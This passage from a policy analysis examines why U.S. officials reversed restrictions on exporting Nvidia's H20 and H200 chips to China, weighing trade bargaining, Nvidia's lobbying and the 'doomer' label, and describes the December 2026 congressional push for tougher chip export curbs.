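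Congress, meanwhile, had learned from the H20. The version of the AI Overwatch Act that a House committee approved in January 2026 counts memory bandwidth as well as processing speed, and it has a clause against designing chips to fit just under a limit. As Khawam explains, the bill would let Congress review sales of existing chips such as the H200, but it would ban outright any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and exceeded the same processing thresholds. Nvidia would gain much less from another chip like the H20. The clause shows that its drafters understood the problem well, but not that the members who voted for it did.

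### Trade, revenue and dependence on American technology

Officials described the reversals as a choice between competing goals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips because this would give the United States leverage and keep customers away from Huawei. Lutnick put it more crudely in the same CNBC interview, saying he wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them.

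Trade talks also played a part. American officials had said for years that national security controls were not negotiable, but Lutnick told Reuters that month that the return of the H20 was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China largely controls. Understanding chips better would not have reduced that dependence. In 2025 the administration also shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. According to Feith, it did so after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

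Revenue looks like the weakest of the three reasons. Nvidia has estimated the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion a year. If it sold that much, a 25% charge would bring in $12.5 billion, less than 0.2% of federal spending. The charge may have mattered more for presenting the sales as a good deal for taxpayers. It also works against Sacks's goal of making customers dependent on the chips, since it could discourage them from buying.

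This second explanation fits the record better than ignorance does. It accounts for the conditions on H200 exports, the continued ban on Blackwells and the way policy changed with the trade talks. Officials who knew exactly what the H200 could do might still have approved its export on these grounds.

The policy has not achieved what its supporters promised. Lutnick's talk of addiction angered Chinese officials, who remember the opium trade, and Phenomenal World reports that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20. Washington had also blocked sales of the chip and then allowed them again within about three months, so Beijing had good reason not to depend on it. This suggests that U.S. officials misjudged how the Chinese government would respond. But McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal was a negotiating tactic, in which case Chinese companies might still buy.

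### What Nvidia's access can and can't explain

The third explanation is that the administration did what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked. Phenomenal World says it took Huang's personal lobbying to persuade Trump to drop the H20 ban. The timing of the H200 decision also supports this explanation. On 3 December 2025 Huang met the president to discuss export controls, then met Republican senators. He told reporters that China would not accept "degraded" chips and that America should offer "the most competitive chips we can", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The administration announced the decision within days.

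At about the same time, congressional negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. The act, by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate had passed it as part of the bill.

American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs the controls, called the H200 reversal inexplicable and said business executives had "seemingly reshaped" American policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further in December 2026, listing a $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration, $1 million for a dinner with him, and a $25 million pledge for the White House ballroom (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about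 national security* (2026) reports that Huang told House members the White House had asked for the ballroom money. Representative Ro Khanna said Nvidia gave the money while the administration was reviewing its chip policy, and that Huang denied any connection, according to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*.

Access alone probably didn't decide the matter, since Nvidia would have won more often if it had. Nvidia lost on the H20 in April 2025 and never got permission to sell Blackwells to China, though Huang still wanted it. It also had to accept the revenue charges, the cap on H200 sales and the 2026 limits on shipments to Southeast Asia.

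The effect of Huang's access is also hard to separate from the effect of his arguments. Sacks and Lutnick justified the sales with an argument Huang had been making widely, and ITIF, which doesn't sell chips, had reached much the same conclusion. Huang may have convinced the two officials, or given them a respectable reason for something they wanted to do anyway. Hall and Deardorff's theory, which treats lobbying as free help to officials who already agree, would predict the second. Either way, Huang could make his case to the president in person, while most opponents had to write letters and testify.

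Some evidence that could settle this question may be gone. Huang told the House committees that he had regularly deleted his messages, including those with the president, though he promised to keep them from now on.

Trade-offs that officials openly defended and Nvidia's unusual access explain most of what happened. Access seems to best explain the timing and the choice of a chip as strong as the H200. Trade bargaining better explains the magnets deal and the shelved ownership rule, which had little to do with what Nvidia sold.

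### Calling the supporters "doomers"

Nvidia also attacked the people behind the controls. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* reports that the company called the GAIN AI Act the work of "A.I. doomers" while the Senate was considering it in autumn 2025. The article traces the label to effective altruism and says the label shocked the bill's Republican supporters. Banks called his proposal an "America First amendment".

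Effective altruism did have links to export control policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Banks had hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute, which gets much of its money from effective altruist donors. Other Horizon fellows had worked on export controls at BIS and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The head of RAND, who was close to the movement, told colleagues in 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". Banks's office didn't say whether its fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon replied, much as it had in 2023, that it takes no policy positions.

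None of this shows that the bill was a bad idea. Its supporters' main argument was about the supply of chips, not extinction. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that chips were scarce, so every one sold abroad was one that American companies couldn't use (Gizmodo's *Nvidia hates the GAIN AI Act*). Nvidia's "doomer" label didn't address that claim, which can be checked. CSIS's *Export Controls* disputes a later version of it, arguing that H200 exports don't meaningfully compete with the production of newer chips for American customers.

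The label also described many supporters poorly. Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on Asia in his first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military, and compared them with selling submarine propulsion systems. Banks and Brian Mast, the Republican who introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House, were worried about China's army rather than about AI escaping human control. Microsoft endorsed the act too, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*.

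Within two days, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar criticisms of Mast's bill, two of them with the same typo. Several called the bill a Democratic plot that would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, approve chip sales to China. Model Republic noted that several of the accounts had ties to a firm that had run paid campaigns before, but it didn't establish who was behind this one, and Nvidia has not confirmed any link. Sacks publicly agreed with a post that called the bill an assault on the president's authority, an objection to Congress's role rather than a view about chips.

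These campaigns seem to have changed few votes in Congress. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act despite the "doomer" label, and the House committee backed Mast's bill almost unanimously a few days after the influencers' posts. The GAIN AI Act failed later, in private negotiations where Nvidia and the White House both lobbied against it. The label may have helped defeat it there, but nobody has shown that it did. The label could have had more effect inside the administration, where Sacks had his own complaints about "doomers" (Bove (2026), in *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism*). But he already disagreed with them, so it may only have made their arguments easier to ignore.

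Nvidia's critics also questioned motives. Senator John Kennedy said in December 2025 that he didn't consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on chip sales because Huang wanted to make more money. Huang has an obvious financial interest, but that doesn't refute ITIF's argument, just as Horizon's sources of funding don't refute Carson's.

### Congress in December 2026

A year after Nvidia defeated one chip measure, three others were on their way into the defence package: the AI Overwatch Act; the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect when chips end up in places such as China; and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

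Members had learned some new facts since 2025. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. The admission about Chinese companies abroad followed in May. But the bills got their biggest push in November, from reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities are investigating for smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* saw a clear increase in the bills' momentum afterwards. The technical case for the bills had barely changed since the summer, but siding with Nvidia would now look worse.

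Lawmakers questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours in private on 1 December and again at a public Senate hearing two days later. They mostly asked how chips had reached China, what Nvidia had known and how it had influenced policy. Very little of the reported questioning concerned what the chips can do. Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China but said his company had followed the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

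Banks asked about the GAIN AI Act after Huang said American companies should get the best chips first. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill that would have required that. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States a year earlier, but he said he didn't remember the remark and didn't know the bill's details.

The week of the hearing also cast doubt on some of the technical advice Congress had received. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to use its own tracking software. The technology may have improved since the group's statement, and software on a cooperative customer's machines is easier to build than a tracker that a smuggler can't remove. But a member who had dropped the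 Chip Security Act because experts questioned its feasibility would have been relying on experts who had an interest in questioning it.

Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Senators could ask him when he first learned that Chinese companies abroad were free to buy Blackwells, and what his own specialists had told him about the H200 before he approved it. If the specialists had warned him in writing against approving the H200, better briefings would not have changed the decision.
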